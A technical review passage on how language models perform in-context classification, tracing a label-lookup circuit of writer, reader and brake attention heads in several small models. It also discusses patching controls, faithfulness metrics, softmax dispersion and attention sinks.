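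| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Difference in loss between early and late tokens | Any text that becomes easier to predict with more context, including repeated names |
| Accuracy with examples | All correct answers, including those the model could give without examples |
| Accuracy with examples minus accuracy without | Everything gained from the examples, including the format and the set of possible labels |
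| Agreement with the intact model | Answers that an intervention leaves unchanged, whether right or wrong |

Crosbie and Shutova used the third measure for ordinary classification tasks. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, removing 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced the gain from ten examples by 63.8% when the heads were induction heads and by 11.8% when they were chosen at random. On film reviews, removing induction heads reduced the gain by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Such percentages can exaggerate small changes, because a two-point loss is 10% of a 20-point gain but 100% of a two-point gain.

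None of these measures isolates the ability to match a query to examples of the same class. A model can gain accuracy from examples just by learning that the answer must be "foo" or "bar". Heads can also attend strongly to labels without matching. Cho and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3 70B that gave the labels at least five times as much attention as an even spread would. More than half of these heads did not give the correct labels at least five times their even share. Such heads copy labels roughly in proportion to their frequency, so a study of matching has to select the heads that attend more to the correct labels, as Gao and Gao later did.

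## A label-lookup circuit traced in three language models

Gao and Gao's study of sentence labelling is the fullest causal test of the aggregation account so far. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all base models, which are trained only to continue text. In each, they looked for a circuit, a set of components that together perform one task, and intervened on the steps between the examples and the answer.

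The steps are easiest to follow on the prompt about the hotel room, in which complaints have the label "bar" and the query is "Nobody answered the phone all week". In Qwen3-4B, whose layers run from 0 to 35, the lookup goes as follows:

1. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty writer heads attend from each label token back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the residual stream there. The "bar" after the hotel sentence then holds both the label and the class "complaint".
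2. In layers 22 and 23, two heads at the final arrow compute the class of the query.
3. Also at the arrow, about ninety reader heads, mostly in layers 21 to 29, match the query's class against the keys at the label tokens and copy the labels of the matching examples.
4. Later layers, chiefly 30 to 35, turn the copied labels into logits.

### Prompts that differ in one place

Most of the evidence comes from activation patching between prompts that match token for token except for one change, so the resulting change in the margin measures how much of the difference between the prompts an activation carries. In some pairs, Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the prompt. In others, they replaced either one example's sentence or the query with one from the other class.

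They compared groups of heads with random heads from the same layers. They also chose each group on one set of prompts and tested it on another, which guards against choosing heads that scored well only by chance. That risk makes Han and colleagues' best head in GPT-J hard to interpret.

### Labels in the values, classes in the keys

Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt makes the other label correct. The swap lowered the original answer's margin by 7.18 nats in Qwen, 5.55 in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the whole change, but this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. Once the label tokens' keys and values come from the other prompt, every other position computes exactly what it would in that prompt.

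Narrower patches show that the values carry the label's identity, as a vote over labels requires. In Qwen, the values alone, at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29, carried 86% of the change. In the eight readers that separate the classes most sharply, the values carried −2.16 nats, while the keys carried +0.56, which is in the wrong direction. Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups of four, and three of the 72 groups in these layers carried about half of the effect.

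To locate the sentence's class in the model, Gao and Gao changed one example's sentence but kept its label, so that "bar", for example, followed a compliment instead of a complaint. In Qwen this lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. According to the paper's text, patching the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 nats of the drop, or 82%. But the paper's table of effects lists the same figure for keys and values together, so the keys' own share is uncertain. The difference is clearer in the eight sharpest readers, where the effect was −0.55 nats for keys and +0.10 for values.

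The patches could have carried something about the particular sentence rather than its class. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example of this kind of problem. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one attention head mattered for adding and subtracting clock times, and restoring its activation repaired most of the damage from removing it. Moving that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats. But an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34 nats, so the patch was moving something much less specific than the addition operation.

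Gao and Gao ran a comparable control by replacing an example's sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin changed by only 0.08 nats, and no patch from that prompt moved it by more than 0.06 nats. This is good evidence that the sentence affects the answer through its class.

The evidence for keys is weaker in the other two models. Changing a sentence shifted the margin by only −0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama. In Llama, patches in layers 7–13 and 14–20 shifted it by −0.15 nats each, while those in the first and last seven layers had almost no effect. The class therefore seems to enter the label tokens early in the middle layers, and later heads seem to have read it by layer 21. These patches replaced keys and values together, so they show where the class matters but not whether it is in the keys.

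### Writing the class into the label token

The writer heads are harder to identify than the information they write. No single writer in Qwen accounted for more than 5% of the effect of changing a sentence, and the top twenty together accounted for between 64% and 92%. Removing six of them did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. The patches therefore show that these heads carry the class, but the ablation gives no evidence that the model needs those six in particular.

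Together, the writers effectively add a single direction to the residual stream, with complaints on one side and compliments on the other. The direction is the same whether the label is "foo" or "bar". This should make it a useful key, because the query has a class but no label yet, and a key that mixed class and label would be harder to match.

Gao and Gao also added this direction to label tokens by hand in SmolLM3, for features that the model had failed to connect with the labels. They supplied the query's class as well. Adding the direction at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and spreading the same total over four layers raised it by 0.56. When they doubled the total, the single-layer gain fell to 0.20 and the four-layer gain rose to 0.69. They suggest that a large amount added at once helps less because each layer processes what the previous one has written. This may be why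 training spread the job over so many heads, though the experiment doesn't test that.

### The query's side of the match

Changing the query to one from the other class lowered Qwen's margin by 1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of two heads at the arrow, head 10 in layer 22 and head 26 in layer 23, lowered it by 0.53 nats, or 40% of that change. Patching random pairs of heads from the same layers changed it by less than 0.05 nats.

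The direction these two heads write is almost unrelated to the one that marks the class at the label tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. A reader can still match the two because its query and key matrices can turn quite different directions into vectors that point the same way. A researcher who directly compared the residual streams at the arrow and at the label tokens could therefore miss the match.

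The readers' matrices pick up the code from the two heads. For each reader in layers 24 to 29, Gao and Gao calculated the direction at the arrow that raises the reader's score for keys of one class relative to the other. Together, these directions accounted for 64% of the two heads' output, compared with 4% for an equal number of random directions.

They confirmed the route by repeating the patch while keeping later query vectors at their original values. The effect of the two heads shrank from −0.53 to −0.14 nats when the query vectors of layers 24 to 29 were fixed, and to −0.04 when those of layers 24 to 35 were fixed. This is probably the best causal evidence for matching in a pretrained model, because it shows that the class of the query affects the answer by changing where later heads attend. The earlier ablations in Llama 3 8B and GPT-J could show only that the model needed access to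 the labels.

The other two models have no such pair. In SmolLM3, more heads contribute, and in Llama, the effect of the query's class extends over layers 10 to 27.

### Removing and patching the readers

Gao and Gao chose twenty readers in Qwen and removed them together on fresh prompts with twelve examples. The margin fell by 0.74 nats (95% interval 0.55 to 0.95), while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by +0.02. That drop is about as large as the average margin on the twelve-example prompts, 0.68 nats. No single reader accounted for more than 0.09 nats, so a search for one responsible head would have found little.

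Llama has a similar group, but it is harder to detect. Removing twenty readers reduced the margin by 0.56 nats with twelve examples and had no clear effect with six, where the margin was already small.

Removal shows that the model needs the readers, but not what they carry. For that, the researchers changed the class of an example sentence and copied only the twenty readers' outputs at the arrow from the changed prompt into the original. In Qwen this reproduced 60% of the whole effect with the rare-word labels "quil" and "zorp", and 57% with labels such as "foo" and "bar". They then repeated the patch while keeping the inputs of later components at their original values, to see which route the information takes from there. With rare-word labels, the changes in the margin were:

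| What came from the changed prompt | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −1.80 | −2.05 | −1.92 |
| Twenty readers' outputs | −1.08 | −2.16 | −0.86 |
| The same, with late attention inputs fixed | −0.81 | −1.38 | −1.02 |
| The same, with late attention and MLP inputs fixed | −0.39 | −0.79 | −1.09 |

Twenty reader heads account for the entire effect in SmolLM3 and a little under half of it in Llama. Sixteen random heads accounted for at most 0.16 nats in either model. In Qwen and SmolLM3, about a third of what the reader heads copy goes directly to the logits, and the rest passes through later attention heads and MLPs. In Llama, holding the later inputs fixed removed none of the effect, so its reader heads seem to affect the logits without later heads or MLPs.

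### Which layers write the answer

The residual stream is a sum, so the final margin can be split into the direct contributions of each head and MLP. In Qwen, the sum of these contributions differed from the actual margin by 0.045 nats on average. On prompts with twelve examples, attention in layers 30 to 35 added 0.66 nats to the 0.68-nat margin, attention in layers 21 to 29 added 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11.

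Gao and Gao describe the late heads as copiers, which convert what the readers have collected into logits, but the late heads must do more than this. When the class of the query changed, attention in layers 30 to 35 directly contributed −1.12 of the −1.33-nat change. But holding the inputs of the same layers fixed removed only a quarter to a third of what the twenty readers passed on. The two measurements use different prompts, but the difference is large. Some late heads probably also look up labels themselves, as the readers do, since the query vectors in layers 30 to 35 used part of the code from the two query heads.

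### Why so many heads

In Qwen, no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs contributions from at least seven heads. Four heads could be enough to change the margin by 1.3 nats between two prompts, since each can go from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, 14 heads supplied half of the change and 46 supplied 80% of it.

The limit on direct output explains why many heads must write the logits, but it explains the number of readers less well, because readers write little of the answer directly and later layers could in principle amplify a few of them. Even a single reader can distinguish the classes. A typical reader's scores favour matching labels by 0.2 to 0.4 nats, so it gives them about 1.2 to 1.5 times as much attention as the others.

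If a shortage of output were the only reason for having so many readers, a few stronger ones should be able to do the whole job. Gao and Gao tested this by multiplying the outputs of three of Qwen's readers. Doubling them raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels and by 0.25 with labels such as "foo" and "bar", compared with 0.04 or less for three random heads. They then removed the other seventeen readers of the twenty, with these results:

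| Intervention | Rare-word labels | "Foo" and "bar" type |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeen readers removed | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| The same, with the other three multiplied by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Amplifying the three readers recovered about half of the loss in one case and almost none in the other, and amplifying them by a factor of eight made matters worse. The seventeen readers must therefore supply information that the three lack, though the researchers don't settle why training spread it out. Noise may be the reason, since a reader's scores vary by about 0.5 nats from one label token to another, which is more than its preference for the right class. Adding up many readers' scores would cancel some of this variation if their errors differ, while amplifying three readers would amplify their errors too.

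Smaller models may need fewer heads. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studied Pythia-1B on prompts whose eight examples all had the same wrong label, and patched in head outputs from prompts with correct labels. The best of the 128 heads restored 16.7% of the lost probability of the right answer, the best four restored 87.6%, and the best eight overshot to 129.8%. Here too, removing the heads that most strongly promoted the wrong label did not restore the right one. A small group of heads can be enough to change the answer even when the model doesn't depend on them.

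### Keeping only the named heads

If the named heads produce the answer, the model should still work when all the others stop contributing. Gao and Gao tested this at the final arrow by replacing the outputs of all other heads there with reference values. They first kept 67 heads, and later searches added 12 more, for a total of 79 of Qwen's 1,152.

The results depended heavily on the choice of reference value. When the reference values were averages over ordinary text, the margin with 67 heads kept fell from +0.55 to −0.88 for labels such as "foo" and "bar". Keeping a random set of heads, or none, did about as well. These averages differ so much from the heads' normal outputs on such prompts that the later layers receive a residual stream unlike any they have processed before, so the test cannot show which heads matter.

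The better choice is an average over similar prompts with the same two labels, or the output from one such prompt. With the second option, called resampling, the reported differences imply these margins in nats:

| Heads kept at the arrow | "Foo" and "bar" type | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
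| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads keep 49% of the margin for one kind of label and 59% for the other, which the paper rounds to "about 60%". With averages in place of resampled outputs, they keep 60% and 77%. With either method, the heads do far better than random heads but lose a substantial part of the margin.

Even the choice of replacement prompt can change the result. An earlier version of the test took the replacement outputs from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of labels. Those outputs still contained useful information about the sentences, and the 79 heads appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats. With a properly matched prompt, they did 0.28 nats worse than the intact model.

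This sensitivity also appears outside label lookup. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The circuit originally scored 87%. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and so did replacing activations at every position instead of selected ones. Another version of the test gave a median score well over 100%. As Miller and colleagues argue, the replacement value partly defines the task. An average over similar prompts preserves whatever they have in common, which in label lookup includes the fact that the answer should be a label.

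The set of 189 heads includes 110 more that the researchers found on prompts with meaningful labels. It exceeds the intact margin by a wide distance, and this isn't a sign of a better circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a score that makes the problem clear:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the intact model's result, m(C) is the result with only the circuit, and m(∅) is the result with an empty circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1. By this formula, the 79 heads score 0.59 and 0.51 on the two kinds of label, and the 189 heads score about 2.3 on both.

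The larger set overshoots because of the heads it leaves out. Some of Qwen's heads push against the label the model saw most recently, and removing 24 of them raised the margin by 1.39 nats. On balance, the late heads outside the 189 have the same effect. The test therefore shows that the named heads are enough to produce the right answer, but not that they reproduce how strongly the model prefers it. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete because removing the remaining heads in the later layers no longer lowers the margin. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a weaker standard than reproducing the full model's margin.

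### What the test leaves running

The replacement happens only at the final arrow. Every head still works normally at the label tokens, so this test doesn't show how the model builds the keys and values there. Evidence for that has to come from the patches at the label tokens and from the writer heads, where the ablation result was weak.

Gao and Gao's test also leaves the examples free to influence each other, which Bakalova and colleagues found necessary on some tasks in Gemma-2 2B. They criticised earlier circuit studies for showing that connections matter without testing whether they are sufficient. The test addresses part of that criticism, for the step at the arrow, but it would not reveal whether a label token in Qwen holds information about several examples. Showing that each example contributes independently would also require removing the attention connections between examples.

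Keeping whole heads also favors the proposed circuit, because each head keeps all its connections, including those the circuit doesn't need. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a simple copying task in five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Gao and Gao did cut some connections separately, such as those from the readers to the later layers, but they did not run the model on the proposed connections alone.

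Makou and colleagues also ran the same automatic search many times, on tokens of different frequency, and obtained 75 different circuits. In all but the smallest model, the components that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The list of 189 heads in Qwen may also be one of several that would work, and Llama's use of different heads in different layers doesn't mean it uses a different method.

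The replacement applies only to attention heads, so the MLPs still run. In a separate test with labels such as "foo" and "bar", removing all MLPs except the named late ones made performance 1.1 nats worse. The removed MLPs presumably help determine a sentence's class, a step the circuit description does not explain.

### Features that never become keys

A lookup by class can work only if the model represents the class. Gao and Gao tried several features that are easy to state but hard for these models to detect, including the parity of a word, its third letter and rules about digits. The model never connected these features with the labels, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. The researchers could not find any of these features at the final arrow with a linear test at any layer.

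The model did choose labels using three features that it represents, namely language (English or Spanish), topic and sentiment, though it used language only weakly in the middle layers. Language was linearly readable by layer 8, and topic and sentiment were linearly readable by layer 13.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers also tried supplying the missing class. On parity prompts, they added the class direction both at the label tokens of matching examples and at the query, and accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 71%. Adding it in only one of the two places had almost no effect. The later steps can evidently use a key that the model didn't compute itself. But the researchers had to identify the matching examples for the model, and it was still wrong on more than a quarter of the prompts, so a missing key may not be the only problem.

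The result fits the view that this kind of in-context learning retrieves labels using features learned in training, which limits what examples can teach. It is less useful for deciding between the aggregation and gradient-descent accounts, because a linear predictor fitted to the examples by gradient descent would also fail on parity if its features contained no information about parity.

### The order in which the parts appear

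Gao and Gao tested saved versions of two OLMo-2 models from different points in training to see how the circuit forms. They measured three abilities on prompts with four examples. The first was copying a label that had appeared twice. The second was giving no label when no label repeated, which depends on a repeat signal and an attention sink. The third was preferring the label of the matching example, even when no label repeated.

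| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | from the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | from the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
| Withholding a label when none repeats | between 315 and 839 billion tokens | already at 42 billion tokens |
| Preferring the matching label | never | by 630 billion tokens |

The order makes sense because matching by class requires both a way to copy labels and keys that contain the class. It also resembles the sequence in Reddy's small network, which first learned to guess among the labels in the prompt and only later to pick the right one. But the tests didn't capture all three stages developing in either OLMo-2 model. The smaller one never reached the last stage, and the larger one already had the first two by the earliest test. Each measurement also used only 30 prompts, and the 7B model got about 20 of them right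 when it first preferred matching labels. I consider the order plausible but not established.

### Building the circuit

Gao and Gao also built the circuit by hand, setting every weight in a small transformer with three attention layers and no MLPs. In the first layer, writer heads copy each sentence's class to its label token, and another head copies the query's class to the arrow. The second layer combines information about repeated labels, and reader heads in the third layer match classes and copy labels. The model ranks the right label first, and removing the writer heads reduces its margin to zero. When Gao and Gao capped each reader's output, the margin rose from 0.16 nats with one reader to 2.53 with twenty.

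This proves that the proposed parts can do the task when someone connects them correctly, but not that training would produce them. The researchers therefore also trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. Each sentence in its prompts consisted of three invented words that shared exactly one hidden class, and every prompt used newly drawn labels. The model learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 training steps, and ended with margins near 10 nats. Exchanging the residual streams at its label tokens moved the answer by 7 to 11 nats, so this model too stored the information needed for the answer at those tokens.

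The trained model used only one or two readers, in its last layer, so the lookup itself doesn't require many heads. The ninety in Qwen must reflect something about larger models or about training on text. However, the small model could reduce its loss only by learning from its examples. It shows that such training can produce a label lookup, but the evidence that ordinary text produces one still comes from the three pretrained models.

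### Scope

The main account covers short inputs with two classes, at most twelve examples, and labels that are almost always one token. Gao and Gao exclude instruction following, long-form tasks and prompts that require the model to track many classes. A mechanism that copies labels also cannot solve open-ended tasks such as producing antonyms.

Within this range, they counted an effect as replicated if it had the same sign in another model, with an interval that excluded zero and a control that stayed within noise. The sizes could differ, and did by up to a factor of three. They did not run every test in every model. For example, they did not test the writers in Llama by spreading the class direction over several layers, and they located the few groups that carry most of the label's identity only in Qwen.

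Names such as "reader" and "writer" describe only what heads do on these prompts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text and found that their behaviour rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested. One head that had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions used the same selection mechanism on many other kinds of text. Qwen's readers may similarly find related passages in text generally, not only in prompts with labelled examples.

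A similar sequence of steps appears in at least one other kind of task. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traces how three model families apply abstract rules to arbitrary tokens, and describes stages of abstraction, induction and retrieval. The circuit was working before the models became accurate, and the causal contribution of single heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Patching activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with one raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. In that task, additional examples seem to strengthen an existing mechanism rather than create a new one.

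## How much attention matching examples receive as the prompt changes

The lookup circuit that Gao and Gao traced compares the query's class with the class stored at each label token. The attention weights across all positions in a prompt sum to 1, so the same comparison can give the matching examples a very different share of the attention when the prompt is longer or contains fewer of them.

### A formula for the matching mass

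Consider one head at the final arrow and a prompt with N examples, of which n_m match the query. Suppose the head gives all the matching label tokens one score and all the other label tokens a lower one. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so we can set the lower score to 0 and call the higher one L. Each matching label token then contributes e^L to the softmax denominator, and each non-matching one contributes 1. The attention sink has the score L_sink and contributes e^L_sink, while n_rest is the combined contribution of all other positions, such as the words of the sentences. The matching mass is the matching examples' part of the total:

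m = n_m e^L / (n_m e^L + (N − n_m) + n_rest + e^L_sink)

With L = 3, a matching label token gets about 20 times as much weight as a non-matching one. Leaving out the sink and the other positions, the formula gives:

| Examples in the prompt | Matching mass if one matches | Matching mass if half match |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

A single match loses nearly all its attention as the prompt grows. To keep 0.65 of the attention among 1,000 examples, L would have to rise to about 7.5. If half the examples match at every prompt length, their total attention stays the same. Long prompts are therefore a problem when the answer depends on one particular example, such as the only one that mentions Tim, but much less so when the added examples come from the same mix of classes.

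### Softmax dispersion

The decline in the middle column is one case of a general limit. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, the weight of any one position among n satisfies

e^(−δ) / n ≤ a ≤ e^δ / n

so every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also proved that δ has a ceiling in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, however long the input, because each layer turns bounded vectors into bounded vectors. Attention that is sharp on short inputs must therefore spread out eventually. They trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, and its attention blurred as they gave it larger sets.

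How soon this matters depends on the head. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B. At that length, a head with the average δ can give any single token at most about 7% of its attention. The largest δ was 14.8, which could in principle let a head keep half its attention on one token among 2.6 million.

One remedy is to sharpen the softmax as the input grows. Veličković and colleagues proposed adjusting its temperature at inference, though they warn that extreme sharpening does harm when the wrong item has the highest score. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) builds the adjustment into attention by multiplying the scores by s log N, where N is now the number of positions and s is a learned constant. If s leaves the scores unchanged at N = 12, a single match with L = 3 gets 0.81 of the attention at N = 1,000, instead of 0.02. Any errors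 in the scores also grow by a factor of 2.8. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that gives exactly zero weight to positions below a threshold, so irrelevant text below the threshold doesn't reduce the attention on relevant tokens.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dispersion in a task with one right item. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of documents, each with a random four-digit code, and to give the code of the document that answers a question. The training collections had 256 documents. On larger ones, the model did as follows:

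| Documents | Right code given | Right document's share of the attention output in layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so material from wrong documents replaced most of what the right one had supplied.

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dilution, but their data show a second cause. At least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 98% of questions with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000. (One of the paper's tables gives nearly 100% at every size, which conflicts with its text and abstract.) A larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one, and some of them score higher. The formula doesn't account for this because it gives every non-matching item the same score.

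Scaling the scores with log N raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, and letting later layers attend only to a shortlist of 256 documents raised it to about 19%. A conventional search model built on the same network reached 20%. Even with scaled scores, the right document received only 0.019 of the attention in layer 19, up from 0.0018. A small share can sometimes be enough, for example when the rest is divided among many wrong labels. Google's Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, but we can't tell whether dispersion was the reason without access to its attention weights.

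### Testing the formula on real heads

The formula for matching mass holds by algebra, but whether L, L_sink and n_rest stay constant for a given head as the prompt changes is an empirical question. Gao and Gao fitted L and the sum n_rest + e^L_sink on twelve-example prompts with two, three, four or six classes, so that six, four, three or two examples, respectively, matched the query. n_rest and L_sink can't be estimated separately because n_rest and e^L_sink always appear together in the formula.

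The predicted matching mass was within 0.1 of the measured value for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. These counts somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy, because many heads give matching labels only a few hundredths of their attention, and a prediction for such a head can hardly be off by 0.1. The formula also described the sharpest heads well. They are a harder test, since their matching mass fell from 0.6–0.8 with two classes to about 0.45 with six.

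Next, they used the same constants to predict attention on prompts with one example per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, which is good given that they had not fitted the constants on this kind of prompt. The formula failed on eighteen-example prompts, where the median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, above the limit of 0.07 they had set in advance. On these prompts, more than nine in ten heads gave matching examples less attention than predicted.

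Each head seemed to give matching examples a nearly fixed total share of its attention, regardless of how many there were. One Qwen head gave them 0.18 of its attention when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine, so the average per example fell from 0.030 to 0.021. The sharpest Qwen heads gave the attention sink 0.34 to 0.36 at both prompt lengths, and the sharpest Llama heads gave it 0.42 to 0.45.

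Part of the failure may occur because the fitted n_rest stays the same, even though a prompt with eighteen examples contains about 50% more sentence words. Suppose a head gives 0.18 of its attention to matching examples, 0.35 to the sink and 0.47 to everything else. If every contribution except the sink's grows by half, the matching mass rises only to 0.20, close to what Gao and Gao measured. But the sink's share should also fall to 0.26, and it didn't. To keep its share, the sink's score would have to rise by about 0.4 relative to the others, and Gao and Gao have no explanation for why it would. They also compared only two prompt lengths, so the budget may not stay fixed at a hundred examples.

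If it does, more matching examples will not make a head copy the right label more strongly. They can still make the answer more reliable, because averaging over more examples cancels more of the variation in their scores.

### Attention sinks as a way to read nothing

Unneeded attention goes to sinks, and it can make up most of a head's total. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement that almost 80% of attention in Llama-3 405B goes to the first token. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, the median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks for about 4% of tokens, and a quarter of the heads did so for more than 22% of tokens.

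A head attends more to the sink than to the matching examples whenever e^L_sink is larger than n_m e^L, and it then copies almost no label.

The first token becomes a sink partly because of its position. Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3 add no special start token, so in Gao and Gao's prompts the sink was the first word. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the sink appears even on random text but vanishes in Mistral and LLaMA models when the input is only the first token repeated.

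A sink's value vector isn't completely empty. When Gao and Gao set it to zero in Qwen's reader layers, the margin fell by 0.33 nats on prompts where no label repeated and hardly changed where labels did. Replacing it with the value from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. A head that "reads nothing" by attending to a sink therefore still copies a vector, but one that later layers normally tolerate.

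Adding a constant to the softmax denominator would let all of a head's weights approach zero, an idea that *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to a 2023 proposal by Miller. When Gollapudi and colleagues added a learned constant of this kind to their retrieval model, accuracy at 10,000 documents rose only to 2.5%. The constant lets a head produce less output, but it can't increase the right document's weight relative to the wrong ones.

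### A signal that a label has repeated

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always copied a label after an arrow would often be wrong. Qwen3-4B seems to use repeated labels as evidence that it should copy one. It gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. The number of examples of the right class can't fully explain this, because the model could still retrieve a label that appeared only once if the other labels in the prompt repeated.

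Gao and Gao compared four-example prompts in which each label appeared twice with otherwise identical prompts in which every label was different. The two kinds of prompt differed along one direction in the residual stream at the final arrow, where the repeated-label prompts averaged about +18 and the others about −21. In layers 1 to 9, sixteen heads attend from each label token to earlier copies of the same token. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then move this information from the label tokens to the arrow. Removing the sixteen earlier heads shifted the repeated-label prompts from +18.3 to −0.3, about half the distance to the all-different prompts. The source of the other half is unknown.

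The signal acts mainly by lowering the sink's score. Adding it at its natural strength to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score relative to the matching label's by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 in three strong reader heads. Random directions of the same size changed it by at most 0.2. In a hypothetical prompt with four examples, one match, L = 3 and a sink score of 4, the match gets 0.26 of the attention, ignoring other positions. Lowering the sink's score by 3.65 raises this to 0.82, with no change in how well the head distinguishes matching examples from others. In the real heads, that distinction also improved slightly.

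This route explains only part of the signal's effect on the answer. With the sixteen repeat detectors removed, adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels raised Qwen's margin by 0.58 nats. Blocking the signal from the query vectors of twenty readers reduced the gain to 0.43 nats, so at least half of the effect may depend on other components.

In Llama, the signal has much less effect on whether the model gives a label. Llama gave one on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. In SmolLM3, removing the repeat detectors raised the margin by 0.90 nats, perhaps because those heads also carry other information. Adding the signal at the arrow raised the margin in both Llama and SmolLM3, so the evidence is stronger for the later part of the mechanism than for the detectors.

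### When training produces the signal

Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch, and their results suggest why such a signal might develop. They first trained the models either on a mixture of prompts with and without repeated labels or only on prompts with repeats. These models developed no repeat signal. The lookup always gave the right answer, even in the mixture, so relying less on it would not have improved the models' accuracy.

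In a third version, the correct label for any prompt without repeated labels was a random one that none of its examples used, so copying a label from the prompt was always wrong. Four of five models learned this task, and all four developed the signal. Their margins were 8.7 to 9.1 nats on prompts with repeated labels and about 2 nats on prompts without them, while the earlier models had margins of 8.8 to 10.7 nats on both kinds of prompt.

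A model must distinguish the two kinds of prompt to succeed at the third task, so finding information about repetition inside it is expected. Changing that information provides stronger evidence. In one model, shifting the signal towards "no repeats" cut the margin from 9.0 to 1.1 nats, and the opposite shift raised it from 2.3 to 8.0 nats on prompts without repeats. Two of the other models responded strongly to only one of the shifts, and the fourth responded strongly to neither.

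The experiment shows that penalising useless lookups can produce a repeat signal. It is reasonable to guess that training on ordinary text penalises them in the same way, but experiments on these models can't confirm that.

### Example order and the heads that oppose recency

*Order Matters* (2025) finds that accuracy varies almost as much with the order of the examples as with the choice of examples, with average standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points respectively. A plain average ignores order, which may matter more when a model has little prior knowledge to rely on. Across eight types of task, Kim found that recency effects were 43% stronger where such knowledge was weak.

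In Qwen, the reader heads attend more to recent examples. Their scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label token to the last, so the last gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an equally good match at the start. Shuffling twelve examples changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts but left the average margin unchanged.

The average stays level because 24 heads in layers 22 to 34, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against the most recent label. Without them, the model prefers whichever label came last. With six examples, the brakes seem to overcompensate and bias the intact model against recent labels, while with twelve they roughly cancel the readers' preference. Llama has a similar group, but its effect is almost undetectable when heads are tested one at a time. Removing any one of the 288 heads tested changed the margin by no more than 0.12 nats, but removing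 24 together raised it by 1.90 nats.

The brakes must do more than correct for recency. If the last label is right as often as it is wrong, a pure correction should not change the average margin, yet removing the brakes nearly triples it in Qwen. The brakes must also suppress correct labels, and some of them counteract a label word's ordinary meaning.

The origin of the brakes is also unclear. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen them, because a recency bias reduces accuracy more on such prompts. But after 400 training steps, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, slightly less than the 1.44 nats after similar training on short prompts. The reader heads had become about three times as important in both cases.

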